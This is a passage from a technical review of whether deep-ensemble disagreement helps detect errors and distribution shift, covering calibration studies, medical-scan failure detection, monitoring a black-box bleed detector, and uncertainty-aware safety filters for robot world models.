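| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8 | 2.1 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 |
| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 |

The first two rows show the familiar result that ensembling improves calibration. In the next two rows, ensembling makes calibration six times worse, even though accuracy rises by the same amount. Both results are correct, and the two cases differ only in how confident the members were before averaging.

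This probably explains the trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found. Scaling each member before averaging makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, but a shift usually pushes predictions towards overconfidence, so the two errors partly cancel. They also found that adding some unrelated texture images to the calibration data, with every class marked as equally likely, helped single models under shift but often harmed ensembles. This may be because the texture images and averaging both lower confidence, which can make the ensemble too cautious.

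Errors that happen to cancel can't be relied on for safety, because the right amount of caution depends on a shift that nobody has measured yet. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On noisy test images, the calibration error was 6.6 points for single networks and 15.1 for their ensemble. Scaling after averaging cut the ensemble's error to 1.7, although Roschewitz and colleagues had found that order worse under shift.

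Practitioners should tune an ensemble as a whole and then check it on shifted data. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared joint tuning with tuning each member separately on image, graph, table and text tasks. Joint tuning generally matched or improved performance, and it helped most clearly with temperature scaling and deciding when to stop training. However, it requires data that no member has trained on, which one popular kind of ensemble lacks.

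### Cheaper substitutes

Some ensembles come from cross-validation. In medical imaging, the standard software nnU-Net splits the data into five parts and trains five models, each on a different four-fifths of the data, so every image is used to train four of the five models. *Lost in the Folds* audited 14 studies of uncertainty in outlining organs and tumours. Ten called their method a deep ensemble, but seven of those ten had used cross-validation models. Much of the apparent evidence on deep ensembles in this field is therefore about cross-validation ensembles.

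The researchers compared ensembles of five cross-validation models with true deep ensembles, whose five networks all trained on the full data, using scans of the pelvis and abdomen and photographs of the retina. The deep ensembles were somewhat better calibrated, with errors of 16.7, 18.3 and 17.9 points against 19.3, 19.6 and 19.9 for cross-validation. Under shift, this advantage was statistically clear in only one of the three datasets, and one shifted test set contained just four patients. The improvements in detecting failed outlines on ordinary data were also small, and none was statistically significant. So the results don't show that true deep ensembles give much extra protection against shift.

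BatchEnsemble is a much bigger compromise, because all its members share one set of weights. In each layer, a member has only two short lists of multipliers of its own, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000.

Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble behaved almost exactly like a single network. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 3.2 points on clean images and 30.8 at the strongest corruption, close to the single network's 3.4 and 32.3. Disagreement among its members barely changed. At the strongest corruption, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the deep ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the models had learned to classify, the divergence was 0.010 for BatchEnsemble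 and 0.277 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so larger versions may do better.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On five tabular and two time-series datasets, BatchEnsemble generally matched deep ensembles in accuracy and calibration. They suggest that BatchEnsemble works poorly on images because image networks already reuse the same weights across the whole picture, but they acknowledge that this can't be the full explanation, since Zamyatin and colleagues also found nearly identical ensemble members in a simple network without such reuse.

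Ensembles with similar accuracy can differ widely in how much their members disagree. Blørstad and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble on Californian house prices. They removed the areas with the most extreme values of two important features from the training data, but included them in the test. The typical error of both ensembles rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, on data scaled to run from 0 to 1. The variance among members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

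An error of 0.18 corresponds to a squared error of about 0.03, so both ensembles overestimated their error on average, the deep ensemble by a factor of more than ten. A few extreme areas could account for most of that average. Overestimating the error is the safer mistake, but it shows that disagreement can be badly scaled in either direction when the data change. A threshold that suits one ensemble also wouldn't suit the other, even though they predict prices about equally well.

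### Engineering simulations

Tangsali and colleagues rescaled an ensemble's spread using simulations of fastback cars, and its intervals then had about the right coverage on unfamiliar body styles too. Two other methods rescaled in the same way did worse. On estates, their nominal 95% intervals covered 92.9% of the values for dropout and 91.1% for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on distance from the training data.

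But this coverage pools pressure with three components of friction. When the ensemble moved from fastbacks to estates, its relative error in friction rose by 5% to 13%, whereas its error in pressure grew about three times as much as the spread did. Good overall coverage can therefore hide pressure intervals that are too narrow. Rescaling on fastbacks can't correct this, because the scaling factor for estates would have to be about a fifth larger, and engineers could only discover that by simulating some estates.

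The spread of a five-member ensemble is also a rough estimate. Tangsali and colleagues calculate that its standard error is about 35% even under ideal conditions.

Car designers ultimately want to know the drag on the whole car, and the ensemble helped less with this. Its average drag error was 5.7% on fastbacks and 9.9% on estates, slightly worse than the 4.4% and 9.7% of its first member alone. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in drag in two ways. The first treats the uncertainty at each point on the surface as independent, so high and low values mostly cancel in the total. The second computes drag separately from each member's complete prediction. It gave a spread 15 to 22 times as large, because each member's deviations tend to be correlated across the surface. Neither estimate consistently tracked the actual drag errors. One reason is that a score that varies from car to car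 can't rank an error common to all cars.

A test on aircraft wings also gives reason for caution, although it didn't include ensembles. The researchers used familiar wing angles to rescale the intervals of the Gaussian process and dropout, then applied the rescaled intervals to angles just outside the training range. Typical errors were 4.7 times the stated standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. Good coverage on new car shapes therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage when something other than shape changes.

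### What a good average allows

Good average calibration under covariate shift is a sound reason to choose an ensemble over a single network when the budget allows it. It also supports estimates about groups of cases. For example, a hospital could use the ensemble's probabilities to estimate how many of next month's scans the ensemble will misread, provided those scans resemble the ones in the calibration test.

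If an ensemble gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers overall. That doesn't justify relying on the stated probability for every kind of case.

| Source of scans | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanner | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| New scanner | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A gate that accepts answers with 90% confidence would let through 55 wrong answers from the new scanner, more than half of the answers it accepted from that scanner. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it would adjust all 1,000 answers in the same way. Disagreement might identify the errors that confidence misses, but good calibration is no evidence that it does.

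Rahaman and Thiery found a milder version of this pattern in real ensembles. They sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using a separate network to judge similarity. The ensembles were less certain about distant images, but their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so they became more overconfident as distance grew.

All of this concerns changes that are visible in the input. Even perfect calibration under covariate shift provides no protection if the relationship between input and outcome changes, as when a robot's floor becomes slippery.

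A hospital that installs a new scanner should therefore check the ensemble on labelled scans from that machine alone, without mixing them into a larger test set. In the example above, about 30 of the scans that the gate accepts would be enough, because the hospital would expect about 27 right answers and find 13 or 14.

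## Does disagreement catch errors that ordinary confidence misses?

Every ensemble already provides a confidence for its averaged prediction, so disagreement is worth adding to a gate only if it separates right answers from wrong ones among cases with similar confidence. Suppose 200 answers all have 90% confidence and 20 of them are wrong. If the 100 answers with the most disagreement include 18 of the errors, reviewers should start there. If they include only 10, as a random half would on average, disagreement doesn't help reviewers find the errors.

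The two scores overlap because the entropy of the averaged prediction already includes disagreement as one of its two parts. An ensemble can therefore detect errors better than a single network, even if its disagreement is useless as a separate score.

### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether unfamiliar images raise disagreement among an ensemble's members by more than the members' own uncertainty would predict. The researchers used ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. For each image, they measured disagreement as the variance among the members' predictions. They also computed the members' average uncertainty, defined as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The two add up to the ensemble's uncertainty. The unfamiliar images included new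 photographs of the same categories, images from another source and corrupted images.

Variance between the ensemble members' predictions was higher on the shifted images, but the individual members were also less certain. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost identical. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. So disagreement rose because the shifted set contained more images on which the individual networks were uncertain.

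This is a problem for a gate, because networks tend to be overconfident on shifted images. If disagreement is no higher on those images than on equally uncertain familiar ones, it gives no warning of the extra errors. The comparison used group averages and didn't look at which answers were wrong, so disagreement could still pick out errors within each group.

Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with larger single networks. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared error of predicted probabilities, so the variance among members again equals the improvement from averaging. An ensemble of four small networks scored about as well as one wider network, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Disagreement therefore marks images on which a bigger network would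 also do better.

Ensembles also had no special robustness. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend, including those that mixed architectures. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one large network to the same standard isn't always easy. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the number of filters didn't improve calibration under strong corruption, so a larger network isn't always a substitute for an ensemble.

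### Spotting images from unknown categories

A gate may also need to detect inputs for which none of the available answers is right. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks to recognise 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on nine collections of other images, including wildlife, textures and medical pictures. They measured the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. When the threshold is set to classify 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar images) correctly, this rate is the share of the other group that is misclassified.

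| Score | Mean false positive rate, nine collections (%) | Wildlife photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| Disagreement | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Average member entropy | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Average energy score | 43.4 | 40.1 |

Disagreement among five networks detected unfamiliar images less well than the entropy of a single network. Overall, averaging the members' entropies worked slightly better than using the entropy of their averaged prediction, which also includes disagreement. The best result came from averaging an "energy" score, calculated from each network's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. Xia and Bouganis conclude that an ensemble detects unfamiliar images better because its members make different detection mistakes, which averaging partly cancels.

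Disagreement failed because ensemble members can disagree strongly only when they are individually confident. With K possible answers, disagreement can't exceed log K minus the average member entropy. On a yes/no question where the average member entropy is 0.97 bits, disagreement can be at most 0.03 bits. Many unfamiliar images made every network unsure, and this high entropy kept disagreement low.

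The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained network had labelled them confidently. Disagreement was the best score there. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree more. A gate most needs a second signal when a network is confidently wrong, so disagreement can still be useful despite its poor average. But it helps in such cases only if different networks are confident about different wrong answers.

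### Networks that hardly disagree

Disagreement may be too small to help on graph data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* compared five-member ensembles with single networks on eight datasets covering road traffic, molecules, websites and other linked data. The ensembles gave the correct outcomes less than 1% more probability than single networks did in classification, and usually about 5% more in regression. In computer vision, the gain is typically about 20%.

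Even these gains came mostly from better average predictions. The researchers kept the ensemble's mean but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of the three regression datasets tested this way, log loss improved by nearly the same amount, so disagreement among the members had contributed almost nothing.

The worst case was a traffic dataset, where the task was to estimate speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The ensemble's log loss, where lower is better, was 2.39, barely better than a single neural network's 2.51. A trivial model that gave the same average speed and variance everywhere scored 1.37. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the trivial model, but its uncertainty estimates were far too small. A Gaussian process that used distances along the road network scored 0.98.

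The researchers explain the agreement with a bound. Suppose that every member fits the training labels exactly and that linked items receive similar predictions. The members then agree at each labelled item, and they can drift apart only gradually between labelled items. In symbols,

total variance among members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average roughness of the predictions, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between linked items. E is the least roughness that still fits the labels, and λ is small if some items are only weakly connected to labelled ones. Smooth predictions can't disagree much, whether or not they are right. The bound doesn't rule out useful uncertainty estimates from graph networks. For example, a Bayesian version of the traffic network scored 1.32, slightly better than the trivial model.

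### Why a clearer signal can contain less about error

In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) show how adding members to an ensemble can make disagreement a worse guide to errors, even though it makes the estimate of disagreement more stable. They were motivated by the screening of synthetic videos, where people can check only a small share of a detector's decisions.

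In their model, each case belongs to an ordinary or a shifted regime, and its true label y is +1 or −1. Member m returns a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a positive answer:

aₘ = yμ + u + εₘ.

The constant μ is the strength of the evidence. The term u is ambiguity that affects all members equally, with standard deviation s. The last term is each member's own noise, with a standard deviation τ that is larger in the shifted regime. The ensemble's decision is the sign of the mean logit.

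Averaging M members leaves the shared ambiguity untouched but divides the variance of their private noise by M. The variance of the mean logit is therefore

v = s² + τ²/M,

and if the mean logit is a distance r from zero, the chance of an error is

1 / (1 + exp(2μr/v)).

When an ensemble has few members, a case from the shifted regime is noticeably more likely to be wrong than an ordinary case with the same mean. With many members, τ²/M becomes negligible and the two cases are almost equally likely to be wrong. More members also give a better estimate of τ, which makes it easier to tell which regime a case belongs to.

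The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's main settings, where μ is 1, s is 0.5, and τ is 0.3 in the ordinary regime and 0.9 in the shifted one. In every case, the mean logit is 0.3 away from zero. The last column gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two regimes' distributions of scatter. A higher value means the distributions are easier to tell apart.

| Members | Chance of error, ordinary regime | Chance of error, shifted regime | Divergence between regimes (nats) |
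|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 24.0% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 9.0% | 14.0% | 26.1 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 9.5% | 142.2 |

With three members, learning the regime would be valuable, but the scatter of three numbers is a poor guide to it. With 50 members the scatter reveals the regime almost perfectly, but the regime hardly matters any more. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at any r, the gap between the two chances of error is at most

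0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²),

where τ₀ and τ₁ are the noise levels in the ordinary and shifted regimes. Doubling the number of members halves this limit.

They also simulated review queues for ensembles of 3 to 50 members, at five ratios of shifted to ordinary noise. The ensemble's answers stayed fixed, and only the score that ordered the queue changed. When 10% of the cases could be reviewed, ranking by disagreement alone captured fewer errors than ranking by entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. A score that combined the mean logit with the scatter, using the model's formulas, gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. When the shifted noise was six times the ordinary noise, this gain fell from 3.4 points with three members to 0.8 with fifty.

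Disagreement ranked errors badly because it is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the variance of the members' logits, where p is the averaged probability. A confident answer whose logits vary widely between members can therefore rank above a borderline answer whose logits happen to be close, even though the borderline answer is usually more likely to be wrong in this model.

The study used synthetic data and tested no trained detector. Its proof covers ensembles that average logits, but the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities. Most importantly, it assumes that a shift increases only the members' private noise, which averaging removes. A real shift could also make the members wrong together. If s rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the shifted regime, the same formula would put the chance of error there near 28%, compared with 8% in the ordinary regime, even with unlimited members. Scatter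 that revealed the regime would then be very informative. The study therefore shows that a clear disagreement signal may not help, but not how often this happens with real shifts.

### Better results on medical scans

Studies of medical scans give disagreement more support. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks with different random seeds to outline brain tumours. They then degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, contrast changes and a "bias field", which makes part of an image brighter than the rest.

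Under a severe bias field, a single network's calibration error grew by about 25% while its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, so it became less reliable with almost no change in its confidence. Average disagreement rose by about 23% under the same bias field and by about 31% under severe blur.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is in squared units. If the members' spread grew evenly across the scans, a 31% rise in variance corresponds to a rise of about 14% in the spread, which is still clearly more than 5%. The degradation also had a mild effect on the outlines. A single network's average Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.900 to 0.882 under the severe bias field.

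Detecting that the scans have changed is also easier than locating the errors. As the degradation grew more severe, the AUROC for finding wrongly labelled points within a scan fell from about 0.87 to 0.86. Unlike Abe and colleagues, the researchers didn't compare images at equal member uncertainty, so the extra response might come from small changes in the members' own confidence. The shifts were artificial, and the ensemble comparison used a single split of the data.

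*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) tested failure detection directly in a larger comparison, using scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with Covid. Most of the test sets included realistic changes, such as new scanners. The best method averaged the Dice overlap between each pair of ensemble members' outlines and treated a low average as a sign of likely failure.

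The researchers ranked methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the average error among accepted cases as cases are added from most to least trusted. A smaller area means the gate rejects bad cases earlier. On the kidney and Covid scans, pairwise overlap reduced this area by more than 0.1 compared with the average entropy of a single network. That corresponds to an expected rise of about 0.1 in the Dice score of accepted scans, averaged over all thresholds.

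Pairwise overlap also beat several ways of summarising the entropy of the same ensemble. This is the strongest evidence here that disagreement can add something to total uncertainty, because the outlines were the same. But the scores also differed in how they summarised a scan. Averaging entropy over every pixel gives large organs high scores because they have long, ambiguous borders, whereas Dice overlap compares whole shapes. Overlap between outlines from one network with dropout came a close second, which suggests that much of the benefit came from comparing shapes.

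Zenk and colleagues also tested a different method, which measures a scan's distance from the training data inside the network. On most datasets it was the best at detecting unfamiliar scans, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. When a hospital starts using a model built elsewhere, all its scans may count as unfamiliar, yet the model may outline many of them well. Poor results at detecting unfamiliar scans therefore don't show whether disagreement can find errors.

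### Monitoring a detector from outside

Some systems provide no confidence score to compare disagreement with. Fang and colleagues monitored a brain-bleed detector that returns only "yes" or "no" and whose maker doesn't disclose its design or training data. They trained five networks with different architectures on up to 18,370 public scans and counted how many agreed with the detector's answer on each new scan.

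If all five networks agreed with the answer, the system advised the radiologist to have more confidence in it. The system advised less confidence in a "yes" if two or fewer networks agreed with it, and in a "no" only if none did. Otherwise, it advised no change.

The detector was wrong on 592 of the 2,919 test scans, or about 20%. It was wrong 8.5% of the time when all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed, about four times as often. Reviewing every scan with a disagreement would cover 77% of the errors but require reviewing 45% of all the scans.

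The stricter rule led to far fewer reviews. Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to imitate departments where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. They calculated how much accuracy would rise, relative to the detector alone, if radiologists corrected every error among the flagged scans. A false alarm is a flagged scan that the detector read correctly.

| Patients with a bleed | Gain when detector says "yes" | False alarms | Gain when detector says "no" | False alarms |
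|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

As bleeds become rarer, a larger share of the detector's "yes" answers are false. At 5% prevalence, the study's counts imply that only about 46% of "yes" answers are right before review, and a 38% relative gain raises that to about 63%. The detector's "no" answers are already about 98% right at this prevalence, so flagging them finds few errors and creates more unnecessary work.

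Fang and colleagues see a net benefit for "no" answers only at 30% prevalence, where the gain clearly exceeds the false alarms. That comparison weighs a missed bleed and a needless review about equally. At 5% prevalence, the figures imply roughly three or four needless reviews for each missed bleed found, which a hospital might well accept. But the gains assume that radiologists make no mistakes on flagged scans.

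The study shows that outside networks can expose many errors of a detector that reports no confidence, but without that confidence to compare against, it doesn't show that their disagreement works better than ordinary confidence. A natural comparison would be to rank scans by the average of the five networks' own probabilities.

### Confident errors that every member makes

In 138 scans, all five of Fang and colleagues' networks agreed with the detector's wrong answer. In most of these scans, the bleed was extremely faint or something else looked very much like one. The study's totals imply that 117 of them were missed bleeds, out of 532 that the detector missed in total. The monitor therefore advised radiologists to trust the wrong answer more in over a fifth of the scans with missed bleeds.

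Zenk and colleagues found the same kind of failure in outlines of kidney tumours. All the ensemble members marked tissue outside the kidneys, and their outlines overlapped well, so the best method in the comparison did not flag the error. Omissions can be even harder to score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of anatomical outlining, counts structures that the model misses entirely as undetectable failures, because a score can't be calculated without a predicted region.

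Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues designed *DEGRE* (AAAI 2026) to improve on a simple confidence threshold, partly because such a threshold can miss cases where all the models are confidently wrong. They train a small network on validation images with known answers. It receives two numbers about the ensemble's prediction and learns to estimate the chance that the prediction is wrong. The system rejects images whose estimated chance of error is above a cut-off, which users set by choosing a target accuracy and rejection rate. Across twelve collections of medical images, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 68.2% smaller on average than with the standard ensemble.

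The two numbers are the confidence of the averaged prediction and what the paper calls ensemble disagreement. The abstract describes this disagreement as a variance, but the formula in the method is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which doesn't measure how much the members differ. For a yes/no question, confidence alone determines the entropy, so the second number adds no information.

Even a true measure of variance wouldn't solve the problem that motivated the method, because unanimous confident answers get the same scores whether they are right or wrong. If such answers are wrong more often than their confidence implies, a learned gate can learn to reject more of them, but it would reject right ones along with the wrong ones. Telling them apart requires information beyond these scores, such as the image itself or a model that makes different mistakes.

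Some of the reported gains are also less impressive at the chosen cut-off. One test on head scans appears, from its rejection rates, to have used only 30 images. With five members, the standard ensemble rejected five images and DEGRE rejected two, but both let two wrong answers through, so DEGRE saved reviewers some work without catching more errors. Nguyen Hong and colleagues also warn that the extra network depends on the quality of its validation data and may do worse when the data change.

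### Where disagreement is likely to help

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from using disagreement in place of total uncertainty. Disagreement leaves out the uncertainty that the members share, which predicts many errors. In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, for example, ordinary confidence ranked errors better than mutual information, a measure of disagreement. A classification gate should therefore start from the entropy or confidence of the averaged prediction and add disagreement only if it improves the ranking of errors on labelled cases.

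How useful disagreement is also depends on the task. A hospital checking whether a scanner has developed a fault can average disagreement over hundreds of scans, which may make a modest rise easy to see. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over days or months for this reason. The same rise would be much less useful for deciding which scan to review next. Outlining organs raises another problem, because two outlines can differ in shape in ways that an average over pixels hides.

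It also matters how the members differ. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared copies of one small language model stored at different numerical precision. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so it added little information. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) instead combined two neural networks with a tool that matches scans to reference brains, and the three had learned from different groups of patients. The ensemble's variance, mutual information and entropy all helped flag poor outlines of the hippocampus, and uncertainty also rose when patients had moved during the scan.

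These results suggest that different designs give more useful disagreement than copies do, but the studies also differ in task and in how they score disagreement. Zenk and colleagues got good results from copies that differed only in their random seeds. Different designs can also share most of their error. In *Wrong Together* (2026), disagreement among language models that simulate people's answers predicted errors in estimated differences better than entropy did, by 0.23 in AUROC. The models still shared 58% of their error variance.

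## Does disagreement warn a robot or planner that the world has changed?

A robot has to judge actions before taking them, whereas a diagnostic system scores one scan at a time. Many robots judge actions using a learned dynamics model, also called a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. To judge a sequence of actions, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next one, which produces an imagined rollout. The planner then carries out the actions with the best imagined outcome.

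Model errors are especially harmful when a planner relies on the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that planning tends to select those predictions. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. The model correctly predicts rewards of up to 10 for 990 of them and wrongly predicts a reward of 20 for the other ten. The planner will choose one of those ten, although only 1% of the predictions were wrong.

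### Penalties and halts

*MOPO* (2020) trains a controller on recorded data, with no further trials in the real environment. It lowers the reward for each imagined step according to how wrong the model might be there:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λu.

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, the total penalised reward predicted with the model can't exceed, on average, the total reward the controller would actually get, so the controller gains nothing by exploiting the model's errors.

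Disagreement doesn't meet this condition in general, because members that share an error can agree. Instead of disagreement, MOPO's standard penalty uses the largest noise level that any member predicts, which has no theoretical guarantee either. The study also tested disagreement as the penalty. Two of the simulated tasks required movements absent from the recorded data. A two-legged "half-cheetah" had to jump when the data showed only running, and a four-legged "ant" had to run at a 30° angle when the data showed only running straight ahead. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

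| Penalty | Half-cheetah running, as in the data | Half-cheetah jumping | Ant running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted noise | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |

The penalty made no difference on the familiar task but a very large one on the new tasks, although the jumping results without it varied enormously between runs. The predicted noise worked somewhat better than disagreement. However, the standard version of MOPO did worse than the best recorded run when the ant had to turn by 60° or 90°.

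Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. They trained four models and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the imagined rollout moves to a special HALT state and collects a large negative reward from then on. This method gave the best average result on 12 of 20 combinations of simulated body and dataset. Controllers trained without the safeguard often improved for a few hundred training steps and then got much worse as they exploited the model. The safeguard made progress nearly steady, and the return in imagined rollouts never substantially exceeded the real return.

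MOReL's theorem assumes that every prediction that doesn't trigger a halt is within a known distance of the truth. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee this, so the good results are evidence about these tasks but don't follow from the theorem.

These conditions were also favourable because the models received short lists of joint angles and speeds, and the physics was the same in the recorded data and in the test. Disagreement only had to keep the controller away from unfamiliar states and actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty in training controllers for real robots, also to keep them to predictions the model can support.

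### Vetoes on camera images

A robot that works from camera images must predict far more numbers, so its world model usually compresses each image into a shorter code called a latent state. A latent safety filter adds a network that detects failures, such as a toppled block, in these latent states. The filter then learns, by training inside the world model, a safety value for each state, which measures how close the robot would come to failure even if it did its best to avoid it. If a proposed action would lead to a state whose value is too low, the filter replaces it with a fallback action.

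Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, showed how such a filter can fail. Their simulated car had to avoid a region that it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into the region, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so the filter rated the drive as safe.

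Their own filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. It treats any imagined step with high disagreement as a failure, so the fallback actions also steer away from such steps. It measures disagreement with a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that uses a different entropy formula and is quicker to compute for these predictions. In a test where the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures, the filter distinguished safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 (the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe ones).

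In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of the members' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

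Disagreement clearly helped, and the choice of measure also mattered. Plain variance prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. On a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe again led to fewer collapses than a filter that covered only known failures.

They set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out familiar data to limit false alarms, meaning familiar steps that the filter flags. It does not limit missed hazards. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 in the car test reduced balanced accuracy to 0.71. The method also assumes that no unknown disturbances occur while the robot is working. The experiments therefore show that disagreement can reveal hazards missing from the training data when the world's physics stays the same.

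### When the physics changes

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a similar car. They trained the world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Khan and Šiljak studied this failure in much more detail. They used Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and a world model called DINO-WM. DINO-WM has a frozen image encoder, whose weights stay fixed while a separate predictor learns how latent states change. The predictor receives the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions. Only the frames contain information about the block.

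The researchers trained three predictors as an ensemble. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to read the block's position from a latent state so they could measure errors in pixels. For scale, the block's limbs are 30 pixels thick.

An imagined rollout starts from one real frame and then uses only the model's own predictions. If the floor becomes slippery halfway through, the change never reaches the model's input, so it can't affect disagreement. Khan and Šiljak therefore tested physical changes in a monitoring mode, where the ensemble predicts one step ahead from the last three real frames. They ran 200 rollouts for each condition and compared each with a copy that had the same starting position and actions but no physical change.

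Disagreement was useful on familiar data. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. The correlation was partly due to disagreement being higher when the block moves more, but it was still 0.41 after the researchers accounted for movement. In imagined rollouts, which a planner uses to choose actions, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15.

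The table shows what happened when the physics changed. Each number is a ratio to the value from the same rollout without the change, so 1 means no response.

| Change | Physical error | Gap between prediction and next observation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels, first step | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

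On the slippery floor, the physical error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. After the shove, disagreement couldn't reflect the change on the first step because the shove wasn't yet in the input. Two steps later, with the displaced block visible in the frames, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. New lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13, more than any of the physical changes did.

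An alarm based on disagreement would therefore do worse on this floor than flagging rollouts at random. With a threshold that flagged 5% of rollouts when nothing had changed, it flagged 2% on the slippery floor.

The block's movement doesn't explain why disagreement was lower on the slippery floor. Disagreement normally rises with movement, and the block moved almost twice as far as usual there. When the researchers grouped steps by how far the block moved, disagreement was still lower on the slippery floor in every group.

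### Information the model doesn't use

Such a failure might occur because the latent states contain no evidence of the slippery floor, or because they contain evidence that doesn't affect the predictions. To find out which, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to recognise the slippery floor from the same three encoded frames that the predictor receives. It reached an AUROC of 0.77, so the latent states did contain evidence of the slippery floor. Evidence of changed friction between the pusher and the block was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.60.

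They then altered the history in two ways but left the current frame and the actions unchanged. In one version, they replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. In the other, they took the older frames from a different rollout.

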